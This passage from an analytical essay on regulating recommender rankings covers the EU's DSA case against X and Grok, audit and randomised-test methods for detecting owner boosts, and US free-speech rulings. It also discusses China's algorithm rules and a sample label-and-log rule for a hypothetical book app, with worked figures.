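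This duty is well suited to learned steering because a regulator doesn't have to find anyone who intended the effect. In the TikTok case, for example, the Commission's November finding concerned the repeated recommendation of similar videos, such as those about sadness or body image, based on what a user had watched before (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had neither assessed this risk adequately nor done enough to reduce it. In July 2026, it made a related preliminary finding against Meta over features of Instagram and Facebook such as infinite scrolling and personalised recommendations (MediaPost, 2026, *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act*).

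The duty resembles the one Graff derives from negligence and has the same weakness, since someone must first establish that a design is dangerous. The platform itself makes the first assessment. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle reports that X had produced three annual risk reports without assessing Grok, its built-in chatbot. She argues that platforms shouldn't be free to decide which connected services to leave out.

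### The Commission's case against X

A duty of care can work slowly, as the Commission's longest-running case under the DSA shows. The Commission opened proceedings against X on 18 December 2023. IRIS Merlin, a European legal newsletter, lists its concerns as risk management, content moderation, deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data.

In January 2025 the Commission asked X for more detail about its recommender system. It gave X until 15 February to hand over internal documents about the system and recent changes to it, and required X to preserve documents about any further changes until the end of the year. It also asked for access to technical interfaces so that it could study content moderation and how accounts go viral (announcement reproduced in EU Reporter, *Commission addresses additional investigatory measures to X*). *European Commission seeks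 more information from X on algorithms* (Armangau, 2025) reported that the Commission was examining the prominence X gave to certain accounts. Agence Europe wrote that X was suspected of manipulating its algorithms to shape public debate in Europe.

That suspicion concerns deliberate prioritising, but the legal question is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of its recommender. The Commission could rule against X without proving that anyone wanted to change Europeans' opinions, so a ruling might not resolve the suspicion.

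The Commission first decided parts of the case that did not concern the order of posts. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches, its first penalty under the DSA. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) lists the grounds as deceptive design, lack of advertising transparency and insufficient data access for researchers. The deceptive design was the blue checkmark. It had once also raised its owners' posts in the ranking, but the Commission objected to the visible mark because it misled readers about which accounts X had verified.

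In January 2026 the European Commission extended its investigation of X's recommender systems to cover all the systemic risks defined in the DSA, including any from X's planned switch to a recommender based on Grok. It also announced a separate investigation into the Grok chatbot, which users had been asking to produce sexualised images of real people (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). That month the Commission also extended its order that X preserve documents until the end of 2026 (GDN Online, *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*).

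In July the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the breaches behind the fine (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision to fine it. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X in that case (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

The European Commission has published no finding from its investigation of X's recommender system. Its list of enforcement actions, updated on 6 November 2026, shows nothing on the case after the extension in January. By early December the case was almost three years old, and X had changed its ranking code repeatedly in that time, so a decision may concern a system that no longer exists. This makes the order to preserve documents important, although it covers only changes from 17 January 2025 onward.

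The case probably won't settle what happened to Musk's posts in February 2023, because X had no duty under the DSA at the time to assess the effects of the reported boost. The Commission designated X as a very large platform that April, and the resulting duties begin four months after the company is notified.

### Finding out what an owner did

Franck and Peitz point out that rankings change continuously, and that users and sellers often can't tell whether an item is prominent because of relevance, payment or self-preference. In Franck and Peitz's article on foreclosure and exploitation, they divide the proof of harm into four questions, which can be put to the book app:

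1. How visible did the ranking make B, and how much did this affect what readers chose?
2. What would the list have looked like otherwise?
3. Why did the app treat B differently?
4. Did this cause the harm that the critic alleges?

The DSA helps most with the first two. Article 37 makes very large platforms pay for an independent audit every year. Article 40 lets regulators demand explanations of how a recommender works, and gives approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks. Under Article 72, the Commission can order access to databases and algorithms. An auditor with this access could find the multiplier of 1.5, set it to 1 in a copy of the system and see which lists changed. Ren's tests suggest the auditor should change several controls at once, because a book may reach the list by more than one route.

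Researchers can use Article 40 to get data only for studying systemic risks and what platforms do about them, so they can't use it to study every kind of influence on readers. A platform can also ask a regulator to amend a researcher's request for data that would expose trade secrets.

To establish why an owner boosted an item, regulators need records made at the time. An order to preserve documents can't recover a reason that nobody wrote down, so a better rule would make owners log every manual boost, including the items affected, its size and dates, who approved it and why. An owner could write "quality" in every entry, but the rule could also require owners to state in advance what result would end the boost. Suppose an owner writes that readers rate an item highly and that the boost will end if the average rating falls below 4 out of 5. If the rating drops to 3.5 and the boost continues,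 quality probably wasn't the only reason for it.

A regulator who wanted to know whether a boost had changed readers' preferences would need an experiment like the six-month thriller test, with the boost withheld from a random group. Suppose 20% of readers who never saw the boost buy a thriller in the following month, and the regulator wants to detect an increase to 21%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of readers, n, in the group without the boost is given by

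1/n + 1/(N − n) = d² / (7.84 × p(1 − p))

where N is the total number of readers, p is 0.20 and d is the difference, 0.01. If N is a million, n is about 12,700, or 1.3% of readers. An app with only 10,000 readers couldn't reliably detect a change this small. Even if it withheld the boost from half of them, it would need a difference of about 2.2 percentage points. Mandatory tests therefore make more sense for large platforms.

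An experiment run by the owner also needs an outside check, because the owner could choose a month when few people buy thrillers or report only the favourable measures. The regulator could prevent much of this by approving the measures before the experiment and receiving the raw data afterwards.

### Matching the remedy to the complaint

The right remedy depends on what critics think is wrong with the boost. If the complaint is that readers can't see the influence, a clear label solves the problem. A label doesn't help on Klenk's indifference account, because the owner still puts B first only to make money.

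That account requires an owner to choose its ranking in order to show readers reasons. A law could require a short explanation of why each book might suit the reader, but an owner who gave accurate explanations only to increase sales would still be indifferent. Legislators could go further and ban ranking for profit, but this would also ban the original list. A critic who holds this account therefore needs another reason, such as harm, for choosing which rankings to ban.

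Noggle's account depends on whether the owner wants readers to think better of B than the owner does, and the log would be the best evidence of this. On Sunstein's account, surveys of whether readers regret their purchases would matter more. Hamilton's objection to unaccountable power doesn't depend on any of this evidence, but a label alone wouldn't meet it. Meeting it would require outside oversight of the owner or an easy way for readers to leave.

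### Free speech in the United States

American courts treat at least some ranking as speech, which limits what a law can require. Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 that restricted how large platforms could moderate and arrange posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't properly considered the full range of the laws' applications. But the majority said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards, and that a state can't interfere with this to advance "its own vision of ideological balance".

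The Court left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that a platform was expressing anything if its algorithm simply showed people whatever they seemed likely to enjoy. If courts follow this reasoning, American law will give the most protection to the deliberate boosts that critics find most troubling. An owner who promotes a politician's memoir out of conviction, for example, will have stronger protection than one whose algorithm has learned to sell a long series.

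Later rulings have differed. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court reasoned from *Moody* that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression. It therefore held that Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what others post, did not shield TikTok from a lawsuit over a ten-year-old girl's death after she tried a dangerous challenge the app had recommended. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another appeals court held that Section 230 did protect Facebook's use of algorithms to arrange posts. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), a third mostly refused to block California's limits on personalised feeds for children. It thought that whether such a feed is expressive depends on the facts about each algorithm.

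A disclosure requirement is easier to defend than a ban. The Supreme Court has allowed states to require businesses to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell, as long as this isn't unduly burdensome. A notice such as "We publish this book and place our own titles higher" probably qualifies. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court ruled that California probably couldn't make platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because this would force them to express views on controversial subjects. Requiring platforms to explain a political boost could raise the same objection.

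### When the state sets the priorities

A government with power over ranking might use it to promote its own views. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, combine consumer protection with political direction. Article 16 requires services to tell users the basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms of their recommendations. Article 17 lets users turn off personalised recommendations and delete the labels the system uses to describe them. Article 14 forbids services from manipulating rankings to influence public opinion or evade supervision.

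Critics of Western platforms might welcome all of these, but Article 6 also requires services to uphold "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy". Article 11 requires them to display content that fits those values prominently, including on home pages and in lists of popular searches. Under Article 24, services that can influence public opinion must register details of their algorithms with the authorities. The rules therefore bar private owners from using rankings to sway the public but allow the state to make them do so.

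Transparency and opt-outs don't make it acceptable for a state to require platforms to rank certain posts at the top. Users may know about the rule and still have no way to vote out the people who made it. Such a rule gives the state the unaccountable power that Hamilton objects to in company executives.

Political influence over ranking is a danger in the EU too, although EU law has no equivalent of China's instruction to spread "positive energy". The Commission decides whether a platform has done enough about risks to public debate, which is partly a political judgement. Platforms can challenge its decisions in court, as X has done. A rule is safer if officials can apply it without judging what a post says. For example, they can check whether an owner disclosed a ranking multiplier for its own books without judging the books. To check whether a feed supports healthy debate, they would have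 to decide what healthy debate is.

### A sample rule for the book app

A rule for the book app could have four parts:

- **Label.** If the owner places a book higher because of who publishes it, what it earns the owner, or what the owner thinks of its message or merit, the app must say so beside the book.
- **Alternative.** The reader must be able to switch, from the same place, to a list without that preference, and the app must remember the choice.
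- **Log.** The owner must record each such preference, including its purpose and the result that would end it, and keep the record for three years.
- **Test.** If a large app rewards its algorithm for results over more than a month, it must test every year whether the algorithm changes what readers want, and whether they welcome the change. If they don't, it must change the target.

The rule needs a test for financial preference that works for any ranking formula. One option is to recalculate the list as if the owner earned the same amount from every book and had published none of them. Ranking by expected profit puts B first, because B scores 0.24 × $3 = $0.72 and A scores 0.30 × $2 = $0.60. With equal earnings, A would come first, so the owner would have to label B even if the code contained no multiplier.

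In variant (a), the owner breaks the rule by leaving out the label. If the owner adds one, (a) becomes (b), and the boost may stop being worthwhile. The earlier label test assumed that, with a label, the chance of a sale to a reader who sees B falls from 0.24 to 0.20.

| List | Copies of A per thousand readers | Copies of B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boost | 180 | 48 | $504 |
| Hidden boost | 60 | 144 | $552 |
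| Labelled boost | 60 | 120 | $480 |

On these figures, the owner would earn more by dropping the boost than by labelling it. The labelled boost pays only if B's chance of a sale stays above about 0.213. Disclosure can therefore work much like a ban on boosts that depend heavily on readers not knowing about them, while still permitting boosts that readers don't mind.

If the labelled boost in (b) is still profitable, the owner can keep it only by also offering the list without it. Readers then have a choice that the label alone did not give them. The boosted list remains manipulation on the indifference account, and the rule does not change that. The rule also does not help the publisher of A, who still loses sales and would need something like the DMA's ban.

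The rule covers variant (c) because the owner boosts B for its merit. A rule about financial stakes alone would miss it, since B would still rank first if every book earned the same. The owner could comply with a line such as "We recommend this because many readers found it changed how they think about grief", which gives readers a reason they can judge. In the United States, this part of the rule would be the most open to legal challenge, because it makes an owner explain an editorial opinion. Limiting the rule to financial stakes would make it easier to defend in court, but would exempt an owner who secretly promoted a politician.

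The label also has to be limited to preferences for particular books, publishers or messages. If the app had to label every effect of a general rule, such as one that spreads similar books apart, readers would soon ignore the labels. The app could describe general rules on a separate page.

In (d) nobody chose to favour B, so there is nothing to label or log, and only the test applies. If the test shows that readers who start the series come to want more such books and are glad of the change, the owner can keep the algorithm as it is. If many of them wish they had stopped after the first volume, the owner must change the target, for example by counting only purchases that readers are still glad of a month later. The test would miss a harm that readers had come to approve of, so the app should also ask them at the start what they want to read and whether they would mind if that changed.
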